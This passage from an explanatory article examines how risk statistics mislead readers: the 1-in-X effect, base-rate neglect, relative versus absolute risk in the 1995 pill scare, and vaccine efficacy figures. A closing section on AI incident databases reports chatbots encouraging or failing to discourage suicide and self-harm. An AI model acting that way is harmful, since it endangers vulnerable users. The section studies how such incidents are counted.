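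The evidence that the picture reduced the 1-in-X effect is weaker than those averages suggest. The reduction was statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction. An ordinary two-tailed test gives a p-value of about 0.10. The researchers also found no 1-in-X effect among 56 doctors, but the confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.7 to +0.7, so doctors could be as susceptible as the women at the maternity ward, whose ratings differed by 0.7.

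*Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2014) reports five replications, three of which found no statistically significant effect of the 1-in-X format. Across these and the original studies, which together made 11 comparisons with 1,131 participants, the format raised ratings by an average of 0.42 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.54). If two people see different versions, the one who sees "1 in X" will give the higher rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the format made no difference.

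Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *1-in-X bias*, asked most of their 975 participants for numerical estimates of risk, because ratings such as "extremely high" do not show which format misleads people. On average, people overestimated the risk by 6.0 percentage points with "1 in X" and by 3.5 points with the alternative format, such as "7 in 91", so more than half of the error with "1 in X" also occurred with the alternative. The difference between the formats was also much smaller on numerical scales (0.19 standard deviations) than on a verbal one (0.63).

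The 1-in-X format had a small effect on how likely people said they were to cancel a trip. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2024) found in *The effect of the 1‐in‐X numerical format on choices* that it could also change choices between a sure loss and a lottery, but this effect disappeared when the options differed more in value. The format is therefore most likely to matter in close decisions. Some guidelines advise against it, including those that Waters, Foust and colleagues (2021) used to assess websites in *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices*.

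### Why the wording matters

If people judged risks only by the size of the numerator, they would make some of these errors but not others.

| Seemed riskier | Seemed less risky | Would judging by the numerator explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,286 in 10,000 | 24.14 in 100 | Yes |
| 36,500 deaths a year | 100 deaths a day | Yes |
| 2 out of 10 | 20% | No |
| 1 in 200 | 5 in 1,000 | No |

Low numeracy, or difficulty understanding and using numbers, is part of the explanation. *Heuristics and biases* links numeracy, general ability and reflectiveness to correct answers on problems like the jelly-bean task. But many people in the original experiment chose the worse bowl even though they knew its odds. Sirota and colleagues found in 2018 that less numerate people overestimated risks more in both formats, but the "1 in X" format did not affect them more than it affected others.

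Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor suggest that frequencies evoke more frightening images than percentages do, because "two out of 10 patients" brings to mind two violent people while "20%" is abstract. This is an example of the affect heuristic, which Slovic, Peters and colleagues describe in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* as relying on quick, instinctive feelings about danger. Fear can explain the clinicians' caution, but it hardly explains the preference for a bowl with more winning jelly beans.

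The 1-in-X effect might occur because people sympathise with a single victim, or because one person is easier to imagine than twenty. *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* (Savadori and Pighin, 2025) compared these explanations in ten preregistered experiments. People felt no more empathy after reading "1 in 50" than after reading "20 in 1000", and asking them to put themselves in a patient's position did not change the size of the effect.

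Savadori and Pighin conclude that ease of imagination is the better explanation. Participants found "1 in 50" easier to visualise than "20 in 1000", but not "3 in 50" easier than "60 in 1000", which matches the earlier finding that only a numerator of one has the effect. But the effect did not change when the experimenters replaced an obscure infection with COVID-19, which is much easier to imagine, or when they asked people to picture the group. People were also no faster to think of an example for "1 in 50". The experiments show that "1 in 50" is easier to visualise, but they do not show that this makes the risk seem larger.

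Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd offer another explanation, fuzzy-trace theory, in which people remember both the exact numbers and their gist, or rough meaning, and mostly rely on the gist. Someone can know that 7 in 100 is worse than 1 in 10 and still act on the impression that one bowl has several winning beans and the other has hardly any. This fits the jelly-bean results better than low numeracy does. The theory is harder to apply to "1 in 200", because the gist could be either "it happens to someone" or "it hardly ever happens", which suggest opposite judgments.

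People may give too much weight to whichever number catches their attention. Price and Matthews (2009), in *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, found that people thought they were less likely to suffer a harm when more people were exposed to it, even when they knew the probability. They seem to have given the denominator too much weight. *How People Use Statistics* (2023) develops a general theory in which people overlook relevant information because something else in the problem stands out. Attention can explain why people give the denominator too much weight or too little, but researchers can predict these errors only if they can say in advance which number will stand out.

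### Base-rate neglect and natural frequencies

To judge whether the tablet caused the deaths, a reader has to compare four groups: users who died, users who survived, non-users who died, and non-users who survived. According to *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency*, people give the most weight to cases with both the suspected cause and the effect, and the least to cases with neither. A report of forty deaths after taking the tablet covers only users who died, the group to which people already give the most weight.

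Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied a related error, base-rate neglect, in 1973. They gave about 170 people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from interviews with 100 engineers and lawyers. One group read that 30 of the 100 were engineers, and the other that 70 were. On average, the first group put the probability that a person was an engineer at 50% and the second group at 55%. By Bayes' rule, an answer of 50% with 30 engineers should rise to about 84% with 70. People did use the base rates when they had no sketch to read, but both groups answered 50% when they read a sketch with no useful information.

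In one probability problem, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. In this city, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and tests show that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Many people put the probability that the cab was blue at 80%, but the correct answer is 41%. Of 100 such accidents, 15 would involve blue cabs, and the witness would call 12 of them blue. He would also mistakenly call 17 of the 85 green cabs blue, so he would be right in only 12 of the 29 cases where he said "blue".

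Jonathan Koehler argued in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996) that psychologists had exaggerated these findings. People usually give base rates some weight, as even the small difference between 50% and 55% shows, but the amount of weight depends on the task. When Kahneman and Tversky told participants that green cabs caused 85% of accidents, rather than that 85% of cabs were green, the typical answer fell from 80% to 60%. In a 1988 experiment by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, participants also used base rates more when they drew the personality sketches from an urn themselves and could see that the selection was random.

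Koehler also questioned whether the textbook answer is always right. The share of cabs in the city is the correct base rate only if green and blue cabs are equally likely to be on that street at night and to have accidents there. This is the reference class problem, and someone who doubts that a base rate applies has a good reason to give it less weight. But that reason does not apply to a reader who never considers how many people would have died without the tablet.

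The calculation with 100 accidents uses natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single starting group. They make the problem easier because the counts already include the base rate. In a 1995 experiment by Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, students reasoned correctly in 46% of problems with natural frequencies and 16% with probabilities. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found a similar improvement but much lower accuracy, about 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities.

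Pighin, Gonzalez and colleagues (2016) are more sceptical. In *Natural Frequencies Do Not Foster Public Understanding of Medical Test Results*, they say that natural frequencies help at most one-fifth of patients and health service users. They repeated the only study that had found a substantial benefit in these groups, and attributed that benefit to how the original researchers had scored the answers. In another experiment, they found that natural frequencies could lead people to judgments that conflicted with the correct one, and did so more often than probabilities.

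Natural frequencies may help doctors more than the general public. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) describes evidence that the same physicians did far better with natural frequencies than with conditional probabilities. For the general public, the meta-analysis and the sceptics' estimate are similar. Natural frequencies help perhaps one person in five find the right answer, and most people still get it wrong.

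### Dramatic causes of death

People also have to judge risks without figures, and may rely on how many cases they have heard about. In a 1978 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans each of 41 causes killed per year. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, which killed about 15 times as many. They also thought murder killed about as many as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many, and that tornadoes killed more than asthma, which killed about 20 times as many.

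News coverage is a plausible reason people misjudge how common different causes of death are. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic (1979) examined two American newspapers and found about three times as many articles on murders as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. A 2019 analysis by Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data found a similar pattern in *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. Heart disease caused about 30% of the American deaths in the analysis but received 2% to 3% of the coverage, while terrorism caused less than 0.01% of the deaths and received about a third of the coverage.

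Combs and Slovic found that the newspapers and the public overrated many of the same causes of death. Editors and readers may both pay more attention to dramatic deaths, so this overlap does not show that the newspapers misled anyone. The experiment on Facebook headlines about vaccines is better evidence that coverage changes people's minds, because the researchers chose which headlines each participant saw.

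Regression to the mean may also explain part of the pattern, because people who are unsure of a number tend to guess closer to the average. Suppose the typical cause of death kills 1,000 people a year, and people's guesses are half as far from 1,000 as the true numbers are, on a logarithmic scale. They will then guess 100 deaths for a cause that kills 10 people, and 10,000 for one that kills 100,000. They will overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, even if they pay no special attention to dramatic deaths. Since many dramatic causes are rare, the two explanations are easy to confuse.

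But regression alone would not change the order of the causes. With the same halving, people would judge strokes to be about 3.3 times as common as murders, and asthma deaths about 4.5 times as common as tornado deaths. They actually judged murders and strokes equally common, and tornado deaths more common than asthma deaths. These examples exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they are among the most striking of the 820 possible pairs of causes.

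Ralph Hertwig, Thorsten Pachur and Stephanie Kurzenhäuser (2005) compared several explanations for such judgments. In one of the two that fitted best, people recalled cases among their family, friends and acquaintances. In the other, they had a roughly accurate sense of the frequencies, but their estimates regressed to the mean. Cases among a person's acquaintances are a small sample, but they overrepresent murder and terrorism less than the news does.

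### When large totals leave people unmoved

People do not always react more strongly to larger counts. In 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much their households would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the amount by only a tenth.

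David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) found something similar with human lives. People were more willing to support a water programme that would save 4,500 refugees if the camp held 11,000 people than if it held 250,000. Those 4,500 people were 41% of the smaller camp and 2% of the larger one. The total is the right measure for deciding where aid will save the most lives, so these participants gave the denominator too much weight.

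Slovic and his colleagues call this "psychophysical numbing", meaning that each additional death adds less to people's concern, just as an extra candle is harder to notice in a bright room. A simpler explanation for the refugee results is that few people know whether 4,500 is a lot of lives for an aid programme to save, but anyone can see that 41% is a large share. That explanation does not work for the birds, because the question gave no total population. Many people may have decided what they would pay to help wildlife without considering the number.

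The evidence that people respond more strongly to one victim than to many is weaker. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, people gave an average of $2.38 out of $5 after reading about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations to $1.43. But Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with about 1,000 participants and found almost no difference between the effects of Rokia's story and the statistics.

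## Should a risk be stated in absolute terms, relative terms or both?

The relative risk and the absolute risk difference compare the same two risks but can give readers very different impressions. A well-known example is a British warning about contraceptive pills.

### The pill warning of 1995

On 19 October 1995 the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the British government, announced that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contained the hormones gestodene or desogestrel, carried twice the risk of venous thromboembolism, a blood clot in a vein. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) reports that the studies behind the warning had found one clot for every 7,000 women on the previous generation of pills and two for every 7,000 on the newer ones.

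Gigerenzer does not give the period in which those clots occurred, but Hansard (1996), the official record of the UK Parliament, gives the government's estimates as yearly rates. These were about 15 cases per 100,000 women on older pills containing levonorgestrel and about 30 per 100,000 on the newer ones, or close to 1 in 7,000 and 2 in 7,000.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 2 in 7,000 ÷ 1 in 7,000 | 2, or a 100% increase |
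| Absolute risk difference | 2 in 7,000 − 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 7,000 a year, or 0.014 percentage points |
| Users per extra case | 1 ÷ absolute risk difference | 7,000 women taking the newer pill for a year |

Nationally, the difference was small but worth acting on. Hansard (1995) records an official estimate that following the committee's advice would prevent 100 to 150 clots and about two deaths a year. At 15 fewer clots per 100,000 women, that implies between 670,000 and a million women were taking the newer pills.

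Many women stopped taking the pill, and abortions rose. Gigerenzer cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales in the following year. Laurance's newspaper article *Health* (1997) gives a lower figure from an official statistics study, which found 10,000 more abortions and 30,000 more conceptions than expected. Any estimate of additional abortions depends on a baseline, which here is the number that would have taken place without the warning.

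Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, took that baseline from the change at the same time of year in years without a warning. They found that, relative to this baseline, abortions rose by about 9.5% over five months after October 1995 (confidence interval 4% to 15%), with no similar jump after October 1996 or October 1997. The increase was largest among young women.

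England and Wales had roughly 150,000 abortions a year at the time, so a 9.5% increase over five months would be about 6,000. To reach the estimate of 13,000, an increase of that size would have to last about 11 months. It may have, since The Independent reported that the rise was still present in early 1997. But UK government figures show that the abortion rate kept rising, from below 15 per 1,000 women before 1995 to 17.2 in 1998, and then stayed just over 17 until 2002. Lasting mistrust of the pill could explain part of that, but so could other changes in how people used contraception. There is therefore good evidence that the warning caused a jump in abortions, but the total is much less certain.

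It is also unclear how many women gave up the pill. According to The Independent, the British Pregnancy Advisory Service, an abortion provider, said that 41% of women stopped immediately. *The risks of telling all* (Stewart-Brown, 1996) cites a Bristol survey that put the figure at 12%, and the official study suggested 5%. If the provider surveyed its own patients, its figure was bound to be high, because women who kept taking the pill seldom needed an abortion.

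Prescription records suggest an even smaller effect. *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997) reports that the number of women prescribed the pill barely changed, and that most of the change in prescribing was a switch from newer pills to older ones. The share of users who had no pill prescription six months later was the same as in the previous year. But a prescription does not show that a woman took the pill. Some women may have stopped for a few weeks and restarted, and others may have become pregnant because they made a mistake while switching.

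Pregnancy also causes clots. The European Medicines Agency's review *Combined oral contraceptives and venous thromboembolism* (2001) estimates 60 cases per 100,000 pregnancies, compared with 5 to 10 per 100,000 a year among women who do not take the pill. A woman who stopped taking a newer pill therefore reduced her risk of a clot unless she became pregnant, in which case her risk roughly doubled. On these figures, stopping raised the average risk only if more than about 40% of the women who stopped became pregnant. Women who switched to an older pill halved their risk and still had contraception.

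The European review found relative risks from 0.8 to 4.2 in individual studies, but concluded that the increase in risk was real and put the best estimate between 1.5 and 2.0. Del Bono and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that later evidence disproved the doubling of risk.

Gigerenzer argues that the panic would have been smaller if the committee and the media had reported the absolute increase. This is plausible, but nobody can test it using the events of 1995. According to Stewart-Brown, the committee did announce absolute rates. Officials also advised women to finish their current course and see a doctor. But they had posted their letters to doctors only the day before. Hansard records that they then moved the announcement from the afternoon to noon because journalists were already asking about it. Some women probably heard the news before their doctors had read the letter,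 and the effect of that confusion can't be separated from the effect of the word "doubled".

### What readers infer from "50% lower"

Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested the effect of wording by varying only the risk format in a real news story. In March 2019 the BBC News website published an article about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory and thinking. One version gave the relative risk, a 50% lower chance of the condition for people who ate more than two portions of mushrooms a week than for people who ate less than one. The other gave the absolute risks, about 9 in 100 for those who ate more mushrooms and 19 in 100 for those who ate fewer. A link at the end led to a survey, and 1,093 people gave usable answers.

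The researchers asked 189 readers of the relative version to estimate the two absolute risks. They asked 313 readers of the absolute version to recall the numbers they had just read.

| | People who ate few mushrooms | People who ate more |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | 19 in 100 | 9 in 100 |
| Median estimate from the relative version | 17 in 100 | 9 in 100 |
| Median error of those estimates | 11 points | 6 points |
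| Median error of recall from the absolute version | 0 | 0 |

The median guess among readers of the relative version was nearly right. Farmer and colleagues attribute this to the "wisdom of the crowd", in which high and low guesses cancel out. But 97% of the readers were wrong, and 30 of the 189 gave answers that implied eating mushrooms raised the risk. The accurate median does not help a person deciding what to eat, because she has only her own guess.

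The comparison gives the absolute version an advantage, because remembering a number is easier than estimating one. Someone can also repeat "9 in 100" without understanding it. The experiment shows that readers do not reliably fill in a missing baseline, but it does not show that absolute risks improve understanding.

Readers rated the version with absolute risks as just as interesting and easy to understand as the relative version, though editors sometimes worry that absolute risks make a story dull or hard to follow. Readers of the relative version rated it harder to understand if the survey first asked them for the absolute risks. They may not have noticed that those figures were missing until they needed them.

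The participants were not typical of the public. They had chosen to click a link at the end of the article, their average age was 52, and about 80% had a degree. The data were from 2019, seven years before the results appeared, but there is little reason to think readers have become better at guessing baselines since then.

A bigger limitation is that the story concerned a common condition. Farmer and colleagues warn that the crowd may do much worse with a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The clots in the pill warning were nearly that rare, so a woman who heard only that her risk had doubled, and guessed that the usual risk was 1%, would have overestimated her own risk by a factor of 70.

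Readers of the absolute version had some difficulty working out the relative reduction. Their most common answer was 10%, although the correct figure was 53%. Those who answered 10% had probably subtracted 9 from 19, and the question was ambiguous enough to allow that. News stories can be ambiguous in the same way, because "a 10% fall" can mean a fall from 19% to 9% or from 19% to about 17%.

Presenting the numbers better also does not correct an unsupported causal claim. In both versions, readers saw the claim that eating mushrooms "lowered" the chances of cognitive impairment, but the original study was a survey that measured diet and impairment at the same time. People with failing memories may have changed what they ate.

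### How the format changes decisions

Farmer and colleagues also describe a 1993 study by David Malenka and colleagues, in which 57% of patients would choose a hypothetical medicine when its benefit was stated in relative terms, and 15% when it was stated in absolute terms. Even when the baseline was given along with the relative change, only 28% could identify the absolute benefit. Writers who have both numbers should therefore multiply them and state the absolute change.

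Medical training does not seem to protect against this effect. In 2011 Thomas Perneger and Thomas Agoritsas asked doctors and patients about a new drug that reduced deaths but had more side effects than existing drugs.

| How the benefit was described | Doctors who judged the drug effective | Patients who judged the drug effective |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction in deaths | 94% | 90% |
| Absolute reduction in deaths, 2 percentage points | 68% | 67% |

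When the researchers described the same absolute benefit as an increase in survival, the share of doctors who judged the drug effective fell to 52%. A writer who uses an absolute format therefore still has to decide whether to count deaths or survivors.

These experiments show that the format affects people's answers, but not which answer is right. A drug that greatly reduces the risk of death is effective in an ordinary sense, even if few patients would have died without it. But whether it is worth taking depends on the baseline risk, the side effects and what the patient cares about.

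Gigerenzer describes a study of 150 gynaecologists, a third of whom did not understand what it means for screening to reduce deaths from breast cancer by 25%. Most of that third thought that screening would save 250 of every 1,000 women. The best estimate was about one in 1,000, a quarter of the four or so who would otherwise die of the disease.

The evidence on understanding is weaker than the evidence on persuasion. A 2011 systematic review by Elie Akl and colleagues, covering 35 studies, found that people thought a risk reduction was larger and more persuasive when it was stated in relative rather than absolute terms. The review showed little or no difference in how well people understood the two, though this estimate was imprecise. The strongest reason to give absolute risks is that readers need them to weigh a decision, whether or not absolute risks are easier to understand.

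### Why doctors and researchers need relative risks

Doctors often treat patients whose baseline risk differs from that of the people in a study. If the relative risk is the same for both groups, they can calculate the effect on a particular patient:

extra risk = baseline risk × (relative risk − 1)

The absolute change in risk, whether an increase or a reduction, is the baseline multiplied by the relative change. Suppose a newer pill doubles the risk of a clot compared with an older one. A woman whose risk on the older pill is 15 in 100,000 a year faces an extra risk of 15 in 100,000 a year on the newer one. For a woman with a family history of clots and a baseline five times as high, the extra risk is 75 in 100,000 a year. A leaflet that gave only the average difference would greatly understate her extra risk.

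Estimates of the baseline can also change. Theramex (2021), a drug company, gives prescribers much higher figures than those of 1995: 5 to 7 clots per 10,000 women a year on levonorgestrel pills, and 9 to 12 on pills with gestodene or desogestrel. The difference between the two types has roughly tripled, from 1.5 per 10,000 to about 4.5, while the relative risk is still 1.5 to 2.0. A woman who remembered "double the risk" from 1995 would be closer to the current estimate than one who remembered "one extra case in 7,000".

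These figures do not prove that the relative risk is constant. Multiplying 6, the middle of the range for levonorgestrel, by 1.5 and 2.0 gives exactly 9 and 12, so whoever produced the figures may have assumed a constant ratio instead of measuring it again.

Separate measurements are a better test, but a few of them may not settle the matter. Medsafe (1998), New Zealand's medicines regulator, compares two of the early studies. One found 10.3 clots per 100,000 women a year on levonorgestrel pills and 21 on newer pills, and the other found 16 and 28. The adjusted relative risks, 2.5 and 2.2, are similar, and so are the absolute differences, 10.7 and 12 per 100,000 women a year. These two studies therefore give no reason to prefer either measure.

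Larger comparisons tend to favour relative measures. Jonathan Deeks (2002) examined 551 systematic reviews and found that relative risks varied less from trial to trial than absolute differences did. Charles Poole, Ian Shrier and Tyler VanderWeele (2015) questioned this kind of evidence because the usual statistical tests may detect variation more easily in differences than in ratios.

Whether a relative risk applies to other groups also depends on how the drug causes harm. A hormone that makes blood clot more readily may well multiply a woman's existing risk of clots. But suppose the sleeping tablet causes one user in 100,000 to choke to death each year, whether they are healthy or ill. The relative risk of death is then 1.1 for healthy people, whose baseline death rate is 10 per 100,000, and 1.001 for ill people, whose baseline is 1,000 per 100,000. Applying the healthy users' ratio to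 ill users would predict 100 extra deaths per 100,000 instead of one. Even when a drug multiplies risk, the ratio cannot be the same at every baseline, because doubling a risk of 60% would give 120%.

Relative risks also help in judging cause, as with brain-vein clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which were rare but showed a twentyfold excess. Farmer and colleagues suggest also using relative risks for small risks that have severe consequences and are easy for people to reduce. Wearing a seat belt on one car journey has a tiny absolute benefit because the chance of dying on that journey is tiny, but fastening it takes a second and people make thousands of journeys.

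### "95% effective" or "0.84%"?

A 2021 dispute over COVID-19 vaccines showed that absolute figures can also mislead. In the main trial of the Pfizer vaccine, 8 of about 18,200 vaccinated people developed symptomatic COVID-19, compared with 162 of about 18,300 who received a placebo. The risks were 0.04% and 0.88%, so the vaccine reduced the risk by 95% in relative terms and by 0.84 percentage points in absolute terms.

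Piero Olliaro, Els Torreele and Michel Vaillant (2021) complained in *The Lancet Microbe* that people had focused on the relative reductions and neglected the absolute ones. They also noted that the risk of infection varies between populations and over time. Many people on social media ignored that qualification, presented 0.84% as the vaccine's true effectiveness and claimed that the manufacturer had hidden it.

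The absolute reductions also reversed the ranking of the vaccines. AstraZeneca's was 1.3 percentage points, larger than Pfizer's, although its relative reduction was smaller, at 67%. Dividing each absolute reduction by the relative one gives the risk in the placebo group, which was about 1.9% in AstraZeneca's trials and 0.9% in Pfizer's. AstraZeneca's absolute reduction was larger because unvaccinated people in its trials were more likely to fall ill during the study.

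An absolute reduction depends on how long the researchers follow people and how common infection is. The table below assumes that the 0.88% risk in the Pfizer trial built up over two months and that the vaccine always prevents 95% of cases.

| Period and level of infection | Risk without the vaccine | Absolute reduction | People vaccinated per case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months, as in the trial | 0.88% | 0.84 points | 119 |
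| Twelve months, same level | 5.3% | 5.0 points | 20 |
| Twelve months, one-tenth of the level | 0.53% | 0.50 points | 200 |

The vaccine is equally effective in all three rows, so "0.84%" correctly describes one trial over a short period but is a poor prediction of how much anyone would benefit over the following year. It also leaves out people who avoid infection because someone near them is vaccinated.

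The relative reduction also changed over time, as protection against infection faded and new variants of the virus partly escaped it. The figure "95% effective" could not show whether a particular person should be vaccinated. The British comparison of clots with intensive care admissions among people in their twenties was more useful for that decision, because it gave absolute figures for a stated period and level of infection.

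An absolute percentage can also have a misleading denominator. While running for US president in 2007, Rudy Giuliani claimed that his chance of surviving prostate cancer was 82% in the United States but would have been only 44% in England. These were the shares of diagnosed patients still alive after five years. Gigerenzer points out that the two countries had almost the same death rate from prostate cancer.

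In one example, every man with a certain cancer dies of it at 70. If doctors diagnose the cancer from symptoms at 67, none of the men survives five years after diagnosis. If screening finds it at 60, all of them do, although nobody lives longer. Screening also finds cancers that would never have caused symptoms, which adds healthy survivors to the denominator. To find out whether screening saves lives, researchers need to compare screened and unscreened groups, dividing the deaths in each group by everyone in it, not only those with a diagnosis.

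### What the guidelines recommend

CONSORT 2025, an international checklist for reports of randomised trials, recommends that researchers report the result for each group and both the absolute and the relative effect for any outcome that either happens or does not. This is mainly because a reader can calculate every other measure from the risk in each group but cannot recover those risks from their ratio alone.

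*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) gives more detailed advice on decision aids, which are leaflets and websites that help patients choose between treatments. Fourteen specialists agreed on the advice after reviewing the research on each topic. Their review was not systematic, so the strength of the evidence varies from one recommendation to another.

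They recommend stating whom the number describes and over what period. "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" is clearer than "the chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which a patient might take as a lifetime risk. They also give the example of a doctor who tells patients that fluoxetine, an antidepressant, carries a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The doctor means that 30–50% of patients will have a problem, but some patients think they will have one in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

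Risks that readers will compare should have the same denominator. "1 in 7,000 and 2 in 7,000" is easier to compare than "1 in 7,000 and 1 in 3,500", where the larger risk has the smaller denominator. A constant denominator also avoids the 1-in-X effect. Trevena and colleagues add that small denominators such as 100 are easier to understand and remember than large ones such as 10,000. For rare harms, this advice conflicts with the use of whole numbers, because a denominator of 100 produces figures such as 0.015 women in 100.

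One suggestion for describing a change is to give the absolute risks and, if possible, the difference between them. A writer can do this by giving the baseline first and then the number of extra cases. Experiments have found that this format lowers people's perception of the risk. That is an improvement only if they were overestimating the risk before, so it does not by itself show that the format is better.

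The number needed to treat is the number of people who must have a treatment for one of them to benefit. It equals 1 divided by the absolute risk difference. Farmer and colleagues mention a heart drug that its manufacturer advertised as cutting deaths from heart attacks by 42%. According to the small print, the death rate fell from 8.5% to 5%. The difference is 3.5 percentage points, so doctors would have to treat about 29 people for the length of the trial to prevent one death. For harms, the same calculation gives the figure of 7,000 women per extra clot.

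Specialists disagree about how useful this number is to patients. Brown and de Barra (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication*, favour it because it shows that most people who have a treatment will not benefit from it. Trevena and colleagues cite several studies in which patients understood it poorly. A bigger number also means a smaller effect, which is easy to get backwards. It is more useful to a health service planning for a large population, since a million women taking the newer pill for a year would have about 140 extra clots. Like any other absolute figure, it needs a time period and a baseline.

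Riera, Latorraca and colleagues (2023), in *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, list absolute risks among the formats that seem to work better than the alternatives. They collected 80 studies and documents but did not assess their quality, so the list is better evidence of what researchers have tried than of what works.

The Making Numbers Meaningful reviews, which Jessica Ancker and colleagues published in 2025, are more systematic. They group experiments by what readers had to do with the numbers and by what the researchers measured, because a format that helps people identify the larger of two risks may not help them decide how much the difference matters. A single ranking of formats from best to worst would not show that a format can work for one task and fail for another.

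Some official wording avoids numbers altogether. In 1998 the European Commission recommended standard words for side effects in medicine leaflets.

| Word | Share of users affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Less than 1 in 10,000 |

Readers take words such as "common" and "rare" to mean much higher risks than intended. In *Words or numbers?*, Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014) combined ten randomised trials in which people read a short leaflet that described the risk of side effects in either words or numbers. For "common" side effects, the average estimate of risk was 35 percentage points higher with words than with numbers. For "rare" ones it was 10 points higher, although a rare side effect affects at most 0.1% of users. People who read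 numbers were also more satisfied with the leaflet and more willing to take the medicine.

People who read numbers still overestimated the risks, and only 9% to 50% gave the correct figure. Two British research groups ran all ten trials, mostly with members of the public imagining that they were ill. In one trial that combined words and numbers, the format in the Commission's 2009 guideline, the words appeared to weaken the benefit of the numbers.

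The standard words also hide differences in risk. Clots are "rare" whether they affect 15 or 30 women in 100,000 a year, so a leaflet that used only these words would make the newer and older pills look equally safe.

Brown and de Barra also criticise the common practice of stating benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute ones. In one of their examples, a US panel advising on sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel, reported that screening reduced the risk of death by 59% and that the instrument perforated the bowel in about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 examinations. The first number looks large and the second small, but a reader cannot compare them.

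If 10 in every 1,000 unscreened people would die of bowel cancer, and the 59% reduction applies to those deaths, screening would prevent about 6 deaths per 1,000 people. One examination each would cause between 0.1 and 1 perforation per 1,000. With that baseline, screening still looks worthwhile, and a reader can see by how much. With a baseline of 1 in 1,000, screening would prevent only 0.6 deaths per 1,000, and the balance would be less clear. Although both outcomes are counted per 1,000 people, a perforation is usually less serious than a death.

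Brown and de Barra also object to phrases such as "up to 30%", which give readers the most favourable estimate instead of a typical one. They accept that a total on its own, such as the roughly 1,300 lives that breast screening is said to save in the UK each year, can help policymakers compare programmes.

### Rewriting a headline

A typical headline about the 1995 warning might have been "Pill doubles risk of deadly blood clots". It leaves out which pills and compared with what, how common the clots are and over what period. "Deadly" is misleading too, because only 1% to 2% of these clots are fatal. A better version, using the official estimates from that October, would be:

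Newer contraceptive pills, which contain gestodene or desogestrel, are linked to 30 blood clots in a vein a year per 100,000 women, compared with 15 on older pills. This is about twice the risk, or about 15 extra cases a year for every 100,000 women. Most women on either type will not have a clot, and the risk is higher in pregnancy. Doctors advise women not to stop in the middle of a course, and to ask about changing to an older pill.

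The headline gives both risks with the same denominator and period, and the article adds the ratio and the difference. "Linked to" is more cautious than "cause" because the early evidence came from observational studies. The comparison with pregnancy matters because some readers would otherwise stop using contraception. A headline written today would need new figures. Theramex gives 9 to 12 clots a year per 10,000 women on the newer pills, 5 to 7 on levonorgestrel pills, and 2 among women who are not pregnant and take neither.

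## What do counts of harm linked to AI systems show?

Most AI systems have no equivalent of VAERS or FAERS. The European Union and California require some AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so anyone who wants a total has to build it mainly from news stories.

### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, which relies on contributions from the public, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about AI incidents and hazards (events that could have caused harm). *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged both with a third collection and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. It matched 1,901 of these to the financial filings of the companies involved, and the companies themselves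 had reported fewer than 2%.

Like a total of spontaneous reports, a total from these databases mixes the risk per use, the amount of use and the share of harms that reaches the news. It also depends on what counts as one incident. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the danger, three cases remained, with four people harmed. For 2024, the same process reduced eight entries to one case.

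The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025. One described an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and another assessed chatbot personas across several platforms. Software that estimated the number of harms behind each entry put the total between 10,014 and 110,025, mainly because of these two entries. A writer could therefore cite a database for 4, 12, 77 or 110,025 harms of the same kind in the same country and year.

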